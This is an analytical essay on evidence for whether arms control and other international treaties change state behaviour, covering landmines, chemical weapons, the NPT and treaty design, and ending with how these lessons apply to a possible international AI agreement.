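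## Do arms control treaties limit weapons?

Arms control treaties limit the weapons a state may build, keep or sell, while the laws of war mostly limit how soldiers use them. The effects of arms control treaties are harder to study statistically because there are few such treaties, and some of the most important have only two parties. New START, for example, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, but no third country had a similar arsenal to compare them with. Governments also hide their weapons programs, so researchers may record a state as compliant only because nobody found its violation.

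Selection is a serious problem too, because rivals usually agree on a limit only when both want it. War on the Rocks, an online military affairs magazine, observes that American leaders have favored arms control when they thought it would give the United States an advantage. The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible. The same change may also affect how many weapons the country wants, regardless of the treaty.

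### Why rivals seldom agree to limits

If two rivals cut their forces equally, they could keep the balance between them and save a great deal of money, but this seldom happens. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections that can detect banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the state being inspected. On this account, states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere, even though doing so could prove their compliance and ease the fear of secret cheating that is usually blamed for the lack of agreements.

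In their model, one state may try to acquire a new weapon while a rival watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, the rival always finds out. Leaving aside the lower value that the model gives to future gains, the state will keep an agreement only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here *S* is the value of avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* is what the state would gain from having the weapon. The left side is the most the state can expect to lose by being caught, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating.

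For example, suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The rival must be able to detect at least 22 percent of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and at least 63 percent if the chance is 20 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough information to verify an agreement. If they don't, the state has to admit inspectors, who may learn so much that the rival would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. For example, no agreement is possible if the rival needs to detect 63 percent of failed attempts but inspections that detect more than 50 percent would leave the state too exposed to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and use it to explain several successes and failures of arms control.

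| Weapons | Could rivals check without inspections? | Did inspections seem safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, because they took years to build, often in the open | Not needed | Naval treaties |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No | No, because Britain feared revealing how few supplies it had | No agreement |
| Long-range missiles, around 1970 | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | SALT I |
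| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–1983 | No, because the launchers were mobile | No | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–1987 | No | Yes, under narrower rules | INF Treaty |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1990–2003 | No | No, because Saddam Hussein feared being overthrown | No lasting agreement |

Iraq had suspended its banned programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspections of those sites could have helped it do so. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

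The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles make a better comparison, because the countries and the weapons stayed the same. At first the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but it later realized it could not safely accept them itself. In the second round it proposed intrusive inspections of a single production site, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow by then, so the new inspection plan may not be the only reason the second round succeeded.

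The theory fits these cases, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and the theory seems to predict too many agreements. Satellites can count aircraft carriers, for example, yet no treaty limits how many the United States and China may build. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examined a wider range of weapons technologies and found that agreements were rarest where military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart and the technology was used throughout the armed forces and the economy.

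If states mainly limit weapons that are easy to monitor, a good record under those treaties is little evidence of how well treaties would limit weapons that are hard to monitor. A limit on one weapon may also lead states to spend more on others. Between the world wars, the naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while states kept arming in other ways.

### Landmines

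The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Treaty, bans members from using, making, keeping or transferring antipersonnel mines. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their minefields within ten. According to Landmine Monitor figures in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, and 32 members have cleared every known minefield.

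For two decades nearly all members of the Mine Ban Treaty complied with it. Landmine Monitor (2021), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found no evidence that any of the 164 members had recently used, made or transferred the banned mines. The main failures were in destroying stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmine Stockpiles and Their Destruction* (2019) reports that a handful of states had missed their deadlines and that two, Greece and Ukraine, were still in serious violation.

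The destruction of stockpiled mines is the best evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty had an effect. Armies would have scrapped some old mines anyway, and states that no longer wanted mines gave up little by joining. But Finland had stayed out for years because of its long border with Russia, and after joining in 2012 it destroyed more than a million mines. It probably would have kept most of them without the treaty.

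Casualty figures are much weaker evidence. *Mine Ban Convention*, from the British demining charity MAG, credits the treaty with reducing casualties from 25,000 a year to fewer than 1,000 in 2012. The 25,000 figure was a rough estimate, and Landmine Monitor counted more than 3,600 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2012. Several wars had also ended, and demining might have expanded without a ban.

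The recent rise in casualties doesn't show that the treaty failed either. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, also improvise many mines. In 2024 improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties, compared with 1,540 from factory-made antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025).

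Comparing members with non-members is difficult because many non-members also stopped using mines. Landmine Monitor (2019) documented new use by government forces only in Myanmar. Bower (2011), in *Authority in the Breach?*, argues that the treaty can influence even states that reject it. If so, the comparison would understate the treaty's effect. But non-members could also have avoided mines because armies everywhere had lost interest in them, or because they fought few wars in which they wanted them. Russia, a non-member, has used mines on a large scale since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so its earlier restraint may have had little to do with the treaty.

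### What withdrawals reveal

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The five governments' withdrawal from the treaty suggests that compliance had been easy while they thought a land war unlikely. Some critics of the withdrawals believe compliance would still be easy. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* argues that mines have limited military value and often injure the troops who lay them. If that is right, the treaty never required members to give up much, though the five governments evidently think it did.

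The states that left the treaty gave six months' notice instead of making mines in secret, which shows that they took the commitment seriously. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. The treaty still affects Finland and Poland after their withdrawal, because they destroyed their mines and will have to make or buy new ones.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because withdrawal does not take effect while a state is at war. In July 2025 it tried to suspend its obligations instead (Mine Action Review, *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*, 2025). Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say that the treaty does not allow this. Landmine Monitor (2023) had already reported evidence that Ukraine was using PFM mines, small mines that rockets can scatter over a wide area. Ukraine had kept millions of these mines after its deadline to destroy them. Destroying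 a stockpile may therefore restrain a government more than promising not to use it, though Ukraine also faced a far greater threat than most members.

HCSS (2024), a research center in The Hague, notes that the United States also left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, in 2020. Sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. The treaty had evidently held back at least one weapon toward the end. The test is little evidence of the treaty's effect over the previous three decades, because the United States may have wanted such a missile only recently.

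The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty for years before withdrawing from it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute skeptical of arms control, argues that this is typical, and that the United States seldom acts on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a treaty may restrain only one side, and a study that averages the two will not show the difference.

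### Cluster munitions, arms exports and tanks

The evidence on other conventional weapons is similar. It shows some large changes but has no good comparison group. Members of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.5 million weapons containing nearly 180 million small bombs. As with landmines, the destruction is well established, but the states most likely to fight a major war often stayed out. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, and Yusupov (2026) warns in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that other countries may acquire new stocks.

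The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty forbids a sale if the exporter knows that the weapons would be used for crimes such as genocide, and requires exporters to assess the risk of other abuses. Total exports are a poor measure of its effect because the treaty doesn't limit them, and a government could refuse every dangerous sale and still export more overall. A better test would compare how members' sales to abusive governments changed after they joined with how non-members' sales changed over the same period.

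Much of the evidence is less direct. A study by GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, found that members had generally put the Arms Trade Treaty's outright prohibitions into their laws and policies, but it did not examine which sales they approved. An article in the Indian newspaper Udayavani argues that exports still follow demand unless a sale would be very damaging politically. Even if members refuse more sales, buyers can turn to exporters outside the treaty. Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty’s Difficult First Decade* reports that eight of the 25 largest exporters in 2020 were outside it and accounted for 62 percent of recorded exports.

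Selection also affects any comparison between exporters that ratified the treaty and those that did not. States with good human rights records are more likely to ratify, and they may already have been more careful about whom they sold weapons to.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. Within a few years, countries in the treaty had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 of these weapons under inspection. But the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Their former members could not afford such large armies, and many countries in the treaty ended up well below their limits.

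The count also includes some weapons that were only moved. Before signing, the Soviet Union sent tens of thousands of tanks and other weapons east of the Ural Mountains, where the limits did not apply. The treaty's inspections and exact figures may still have discouraged neighbors from rearming against each other. But the treaty's effect on the reductions cannot be separated from the effect of the end of the Cold War. Russia stopped carrying out the treaty in 2007 and left in 2023.

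### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles totaling about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified their destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. *Our WMD treaties are working* counts the convention among the agreements that have curbed the spread and use of the most destructive weapons.

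Inspectors can confirm that weapons are gone, but they cannot establish what would have happened to them without the convention. The four states still outside it (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) are too few and too unusual to serve as a comparison group. The main owners' earlier plans for their weapons are more useful evidence.

The United States and Russia held about 68,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them. Congress had ordered the American army to destroy most of its older chemical weapons in 1985, partly because newer ones were to replace them. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. If they had done so, they would have destroyed about 58,000 tonnes without the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the convention would deserve credit for only the last 10,000.

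The estimate of 10,000 tonnes is probably too low. The 1990 agreement never took effect, and both governments made it while already negotiating the convention. Russia also needed foreign money to destroy its weapons, and other governments might have been less willing to give it without a binding treaty. The convention could account for much more than the estimate, but nobody can say how much.

The two countries also missed the final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. During those years they were violating the convention but still destroying weapons, at least partly because of it.

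Inspectors verify the destruction only of weapons that governments declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors later found gaps in the declaration, and the Syrian government went on to use sarin and chlorine. After that government fell in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said there might be more than 100 sites connected with chemical weapons, far more than Syria had declared.

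Syria almost certainly would not have given up its declared 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013 without outside pressure. The threat of air strikes may have mattered more than the treaty, which gave the government a way to avoid them. Removing the declared stock probably prevented some chemical attacks, but others still took place.

Russia is a harder case because it declared in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. The following year, attackers in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent that no country had declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspectors have also found a riot-control agent, which the convention bans as a weapon of war, in samples that Ukraine collected from the front. These cases show that the convention has not eliminated chemical weapons, but they involve much smaller amounts than the declared stockpiles, so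 the convention may still have had a large effect.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The strongest statistical evidence on arms control concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and bans them for all other members. Those other members must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material.

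*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research center CSIS, notes that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This apparent success may overstate the treaty's effect, because many members never wanted nuclear weapons and several countries that did want them stayed out. In the early years Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* therefore compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence."

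The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen statistical studies of whether membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was associated with less proliferation. Six found that it was, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The count appears in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to correct for selection. They matched members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty with similar non-members, partly on each country's estimated probability of ratifying, and ran a regression on the matched records to test whether members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. The effect on acquiring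 nuclear weapons was also significant.

We would expect about 67 years of pursuit per 1,000 yearly records outside the treaty and 11 per 1,000 inside it, a reduction of 83 percent.

However, few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, and a single program can account for many yearly records. In this example, discovering one more secret 11-year program would double the rate for members. Researchers also disagree about when known programs began and ended. CSIS notes that small changes in how studies classify such cases can alter their conclusions.

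Secrecy could bias the result in the treaty's favor, because members have an extra reason to hide a banned program. But secrecy could explain the whole difference only if researchers had missed about five of every six years in which members pursued such programs. That seems unlikely, because investigators eventually exposed the programs of several members, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and studies can count those years.

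A more serious objection is that countries may join the treaty for reasons the study did not measure. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so matching may fail to separate a country that never wanted nuclear weapons from one that joined under pressure and then found that inspections made a secret program too risky. The treaty changed only the second country's behavior. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure of preferences is imperfect. Their sensitivity tests suggest that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite strong to reverse the result, though a weaker one could still inflate the estimated effect.

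South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil had given up their ambitions to build them before they joined later in the decade. For these countries, membership mostly confirmed a decision their governments had already made. South Korea, by contrast, had a weapons program when it ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure, and it gave the program up over the next few years. The treaty made a secret program riskier, but South Korea also depended on American troops for its defense, and Washington had made clear that a bomb would endanger that protection.

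## Which treaty terms go with measurable effects?

Negotiators control only a treaty's text. The American pressure on South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons program, for example, was not part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators can add inspectors or penalties, decide how long an agreement lasts and how members may leave, and choose how many states to invite. Researchers have tried to find out which of these choices go with better results.

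### Penalties, complaints, oversight and transparency

Hoffman's 2022 analysis compared four kinds of mechanism in treaties outside trade and finance. The Global Strategy Lab reports that only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results.

| Mechanism | What it provides | Associated with better results? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | A penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion | Yes |
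| Complaint | A way to allege that a member has broken the rules | No |
| Oversight | A body that monitors or reviews what members do | No |
| Transparency | A duty to disclose information | No |

Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus that a term counted as enforcement if it specified a consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Trade and finance treaties did well with or without such terms. That may be because trade partners can punish each other anyway, for example by raising their own tariffs when another government raises its tariffs.

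The comparison covers at most 33 treaties, since it excludes the 20 of the 53 that dealt with trade and finance, and only some of the 33 had penalties. The averages pool study estimates, so a treaty studied ten times can count for more than one studied once. The averages are also Z-statistics, which don't measure how much a penalty improves behavior.

A significant result for enforcement does not prove that it works better than oversight. Suppose treaties with enforcement have an average Z-statistic of 0.9, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.7, and those with oversight average 0.5, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.3. Only the enforcement average is statistically significant. But the difference between the two averages is 0.4, with an interval from about −0.7 to 1.5, so we can't tell from the data which works better.

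Testing four mechanisms also makes a false positive more likely. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 10 percent chance that at least one would look significantly beneficial. The team planned a comparison by enforcement before it had its results, which makes a chance finding less likely. But the plan that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2016 put "naming and shaming" in the same category as fines and legal penalties, while Poirier's definition is narrower.

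### A penalty needs someone to detect the violation

Negotiators may still need oversight despite this result, because its effect can depend on whether a treaty has penalties. If a violation brings a fine of 50 and inspectors catch 10 percent of violations, a cheat can expect to lose 5. If they catch 60 percent, the expected loss rises to 30. Without a fine, the loss is zero at either rate, so better inspections achieve nothing. In this example, oversight is essential in treaties with penalties, but an analysis that averages over treaties with and without them could easily miss its value.

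The penalty for a violation need not be written into the treaty. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, observes that monitoring lets states answer violations in kind even when the agreement has no formal punishment. Arms control often works this way. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the punishment for cheating is an arms race or a war, and inspections matter because the rival learns from them when to respond. A researcher coding the text of such a treaty would record oversight without enforcement.

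Formal penalties don't guarantee good results. The European and American conventions on human rights both have courts that can order governments to pay compensation, yet both were among the treaties with negative results in the 2022 analysis.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a penalty. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* follows two scholars, Skodvin and Hovi, in defining it as the threat or use of material consequences. The Chemical Weapons Convention barely meets this definition. Its members can recommend collective measures or refer a grave case to the United Nations Security Council, neither of which stopped Syria's gas attacks. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure is much stronger. With so few treaties in the comparison, moving one or two borderline cases to the other group might change the result.

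### Terms follow the subject

*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, an article that looks to other treaties for lessons on drug-resistant infections, explains that states choose these mechanisms to suit the problem. Trade agreements can rely on members withdrawing benefits from each other. Human rights treaties cannot, so they use reporting, monitoring and individual complaints. Disarmament treaties use independent inspections because every member has an interest in whether the others comply.

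Comparing mechanisms therefore partly means comparing subjects. Suppose ten human rights treaties have an average Z-statistic of 0 and ten maritime treaties have an average of 1, and penalties make no difference to either. If eight of the maritime treaties have penalties and only two of the human rights treaties do, the treaties with penalties will average 0.8 and the rest 0.2. Penalties will look effective even though the difference comes entirely from the treaties' subjects.

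Comparing treaties within one field would solve this, but 33 treaties across five fields average fewer than seven per field. In some fields, the treaties' terms also vary little. The Stimson Center's *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* (2025) says that follow-up mechanisms in environmental agreements, where they exist, are meant to help members comply and do not include sanctions. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are a well-known exception, but with only one exception, researchers can't separate the effect of penalties from the effects of the treaty's other unusual features.

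### Why states accept or demand penalties

Even within one field, states choose their terms for reasons that also affect how they behave. This can bias the comparison in either direction.

Fines in a treaty can appear to work even when they have no effect. Suppose the members of one pollution treaty had already decided to cut emissions by 20 percent, so they agree to fines they never expect to pay, while the members of another plan no cuts and refuse fines. Emissions would fall by 20 percent under the first treaty and stay the same under the second, but the fines would not have caused the difference. Adding fines to the second treaty would not reduce emissions, and its members might leave.

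Suppose there are two fishing treaties. In the first, the catch is so valuable that 60 percent of boats would exceed their quotas without fines, so the members insist on fines, which reduce the share to 30 percent. In the second, only 10 percent of boats would exceed their quotas, so the members don't adopt fines. Cheating is three times as common under the treaty with fines, even though the fines cut it in half.

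Some evidence suggests that states demand stricter terms from partners they trust less. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, read the termination clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties and calculated how many years each would stay in force if one side gave notice the day after ratification. When the country exporting capital was a democracy, this period was longer the less democratic its partner was, probably because investors have more to fear from a government that courts and voters do not restrain. A researcher who ignored this might find that long commitments went with worse treatment of investors and conclude that the commitments were useless or harmful.

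The same study found no such pattern when the exporter was an autocracy. Huikuri and Shim argue that democracies face a dilemma, because the clause binds both sides and a future government may want to regulate foreign companies more strictly. Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power, for example, led to a costly dispute with investors. Democracies therefore accept a long commitment only where they think they need it.

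Downs and his co-authors argued that treaties that demand more need stronger enforcement, because states can gain more by cheating on them. If they are right, the treaties with penalties will often be the ones that demand most, and part of the apparent benefit of enforcement may come from the demands themselves.

### Does reporting help after all?

The null result for oversight conflicts with some research on governments' reports to human rights committees. Creamer and Simmons, in *The Proof Is in the Process*, cite recent studies that associate this reporting with better practices. They document four ways it might help: officials absorb international norms, ministries learn how to carry out reforms, activists get an occasion to campaign, and the committees' work develops the law.

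Both findings could be correct. The 2022 analysis compared treaties with and without an oversight mechanism, while the reporting studies look at what happens when governments use one. A treaty counts as having oversight even if its committee receives no reports and so can hardly change anything. But governments that report on time and answer questions may be the ones already trying to improve, and documenting four plausible causal mechanisms doesn't rule that out.

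*Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* (Foster and Voigt, 2024) suggests that there may be better ways than court proceedings to get members to keep their obligations, and points to the "in-house" bodies that many recent treaties have set up to promote compliance. This is reasonable where a government wants to comply but lacks money or trained staff, but less convincing where the government gains from cheating. A comparison that mixes the two situations is a poor test of either courts or in-house bodies.

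### Small and large negotiations

Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have smaller effects in the 2022 analysis. The Global Strategy Lab calls this relationship "suggestive." Poirier described treaties with fewer than about five countries as more effective. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the WTO had measurable effects, while those negotiated through United Nations agencies and human rights organizations did not.

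The team's main explanation is that large negotiations weaken the text, because if every country must agree, each can remove the clause it likes least. Poirier adds that countries in a small group may already think alike, feel more committed to the result or hold each other to account more easily. But countries that already think alike may have been heading toward the same policies without a treaty.

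The size of a negotiation is also hard to separate from its subject. Four countries founded the trade bloc Mercosur, while most of the world took part in the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties, which generally did better.

The effects of large treaties are also harder to detect statistically, because there are few non-members to compare with. In a simple comparison of 200 countries, an effect of the same size produces a Z-statistic about 2.3 times as large with 100 members as with 190. But this cannot explain why the smallest treaties did best, since a treaty with five members divides countries at least as unevenly.

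A treaty that excludes countries may achieve less in total, even if its members change more on average. Five countries that cut their emissions by 30 percent may achieve less than 100 countries that cut theirs by 5 percent, and their factories may move elsewhere. States can sometimes avoid this problem by starting with a few members and adding more later, as the GATT did. Its founders largely settled the terms on which others joined.

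### Deep and shallow trade agreements

Trade agreements offer a better test of whether a treaty's demands matter, because hundreds of them cover the same subject. In 2014 the political scientists Andreas Dür, Leonardo Baccini and Manfred Elsig introduced a dataset that codes the contents of 587 of them. Their simplest measure of depth gives an agreement one point for removing nearly all tariffs and one for substantial provisions in each of six other areas: services, investment, standards, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. They found that trade agreements increased trade on average, but deep agreements accounted for most of the effect.

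This fits the argument that shallow treaties change little, though the dataset measures depth only from the treaty text. Two governments that already buy freely from each other's companies could sign a long chapter on procurement and change nothing. Governments are also more likely to negotiate deep agreements with countries if trade between them is already growing, because their companies ask for such agreements.

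Huikuri and Shim note that deep agreements also tend to be flexible, since governments accept tougher obligations more readily if they can suspend them in an emergency. An estimate of the effect of deep agreements therefore usually includes the effect of their escape clauses. Removing those clauses to make an agreement stricter might weaken it, if governments then broke the rules or never joined.

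Subramanian and Wei compared types of goods and found that rich GATT members' extra imports followed their own tariff cuts. Their comparison is stronger evidence because it looks at different obligations of the same countries.

### How long an agreement lasts

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared how long two legal forms of US international agreement last, treating durability as a sign of commitment. In American law, a "treaty" needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can conclude an "executive agreement" without it. Both are binding under international law. Nyarko studied agreements from 1982 to 2012 and found that treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop off the government's list of agreements in force in any given year, even after allowing for subject, partner country, president and divided government. Nyarko concluded that the treaty form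 signals a stronger commitment.

Koremenos replied that the analysis had left out how long each agreement was meant to last. Suppose 60 of 100 executive agreements have five-year terms. After six years those 60 will have expired, and a survival analysis will count them as failures even if every party kept its promises. Koremenos compared this to calling a hospital treatment a failure because the patient's broken leg has healed and the visits have stopped.

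Her evidence comes from a random sample of 234 agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series, concluded between 1925 and 2004. One set of coders recorded the problem each agreement addressed and another recorded its terms, so that knowing one could not influence the coding of the other. More than half of the agreements were meant to be temporary. In 60 percent of the sample, future events could greatly change who gained from the agreement, and states were more likely to give these agreements a fixed duration.

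One of Koremenos's examples is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set a quota for each exporting country. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent deal would have been almost impossible, but each side could accept a temporary one. The members negotiated new quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Cooperation continued for about 25 years through a series of short agreements. These agreements also required more of their members than many permanent treaties do, some of which last because they are too vague to be a burden.

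The United States took part in 76 of the 234 agreements. Among these, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to address uncertain conditions and to have an end date. This is a plausible alternative explanation for Nyarko's result, but it doesn't establish that legal form makes no difference. Showing that would require repeating Nyarko's analysis with each agreement's intended length included. Even then, the result would show which agreements survive, not whether they change what governments do.

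### Leaving a treaty

Exit clauses vary widely. Huikuri and Shim note that a country can leave the IMF at any time, while the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws. Some investment treaties allow withdrawal only during a short window and renew automatically if a government misses it. In earlier research, Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau found that waiting periods for withdrawal are longer where one state's early departure would hurt the others.

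An easy exit can also make joining acceptable to reluctant states. Peacock (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, cites research on Article 50, the European Union's withdrawal clause. Before the Union expanded eastward in 2004, the incoming members campaigned for the clause, with British and Danish support, as protection against policies they might later oppose. If easy exits attract reluctant states, those states may well be the most likely to leave. A simple comparison of treaties with and without easy exits would then attribute departures to the clause when they have more to do with which states joined.

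The Paris Agreement's waiting period delayed the American withdrawal but did not preserve the policy of carrying out the agreement. Members could not give notice to leave during the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States was outside the agreement for 107 days. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the clause largely removed the practical impact of the withdrawal. That is true of legal membership, but the administration had said in 2017 that it would immediately stop carrying out the agreement.

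Notice may be more useful in arms control, where it can give a state time to prepare before its rival is free of a limit. But a rival that intends to cheat has little reason to give notice.

### Who inspects whom

Verification terms are the most relevant to arms control. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) analyzed 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

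In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Under the INF Treaty, for example, about 30 American inspectors spent 13 years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, checking what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with more parties used inspectors from an international organization 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for two-party treaties. These organizations were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

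All ten clauses that forbade interference with a rival's surveillance, such as its satellites, were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty with many members should protect national surveillance too, although this would be new.

These figures show what states agreed to, not whether any design made them comply. International inspectors may be common in large treaties because they work well, or because nearly 200 governments cannot practically inspect each other. The 99 mechanisms also aren't independent choices, since treaties have three each on average and negotiators copy earlier texts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the record "already points to the architecture" for an AI treaty, namely continuous monitoring backed by on-site inspections. That design may be sensible, but the counts cannot show whether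 it would restrain anyone.

The paper makes one observation about how treaty terms have performed in practice, which is that states have tended not to demand special "challenge" inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. It therefore proposes that unusual readings from the monitoring system should trigger an inspection automatically. That would remove one political obstacle, although a government could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

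### How strong the evidence is for each term

| Term | Evidence that it changes behavior |
|---|---|
| Specific, demanding obligations in trade agreements | Some causal support, from differences between goods within the same countries |
| Enforcement outside trade and finance | Correlation across at most 33 treaties |
| Investor arbitration | Correlations that conflict |
| Oversight and reporting | Correlations that conflict |
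| Complaint and transparency mechanisms | No correlation in the pooled analysis |
| Small negotiations | Correlation, closely tied to subject |
| Fixed terms, exit clauses and notice periods | Mostly untested; the research explains why states choose them |
| Treaty or executive agreement | A disputed correlation with durability; effect on behavior untested |
| Type of inspector | Untested; the data describe designs |

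Better evidence could come from treaties whose terms changed while their subject and members stayed roughly the same, and the WTO's system for settling disputes is a promising case. Under the GATT, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. Since 1995, it has been able to do so only if every other member agrees. But the same negotiations changed much else, so a rise in trade after 1995 would not show the effect of enforcement alone. A closer test would compare how often governments that lost cases removed the disputed barriers before and after the change. That comparison would still be imperfect, because governments may have brought different kinds of cases once they knew the loser could no longer block the ruling.

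## How closely would an AI agreement resemble the treaties that were studied?

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may become. By late 2026 the main options were a convention that only one signatory had ratified, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, a British plan for an international compact, and several proposals to cap the computation used to train AI systems. Only the caps would clearly restrain frontier AI, and no group of governments has agreed to one.

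### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty (Council of Europe 2024) requires governments to ensure that their own use of AI, and its use by companies working for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each government may either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures." The treaty excludes national defense, and governments need not apply it to work that protects national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty therefore usually wouldn't apply to a company training a new system, even the most capable in the world.

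GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a think tank's study of the negotiations, concludes that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably make the convention less effective, and notes that China was absent. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, British minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the convention as flexible and said it created no new human rights obligations.

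In Downs's terms, the convention is a shallow treaty. The European Union has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which it passed before the convention opened for signature, so it can meet that obligation without changing how it regulates any company.

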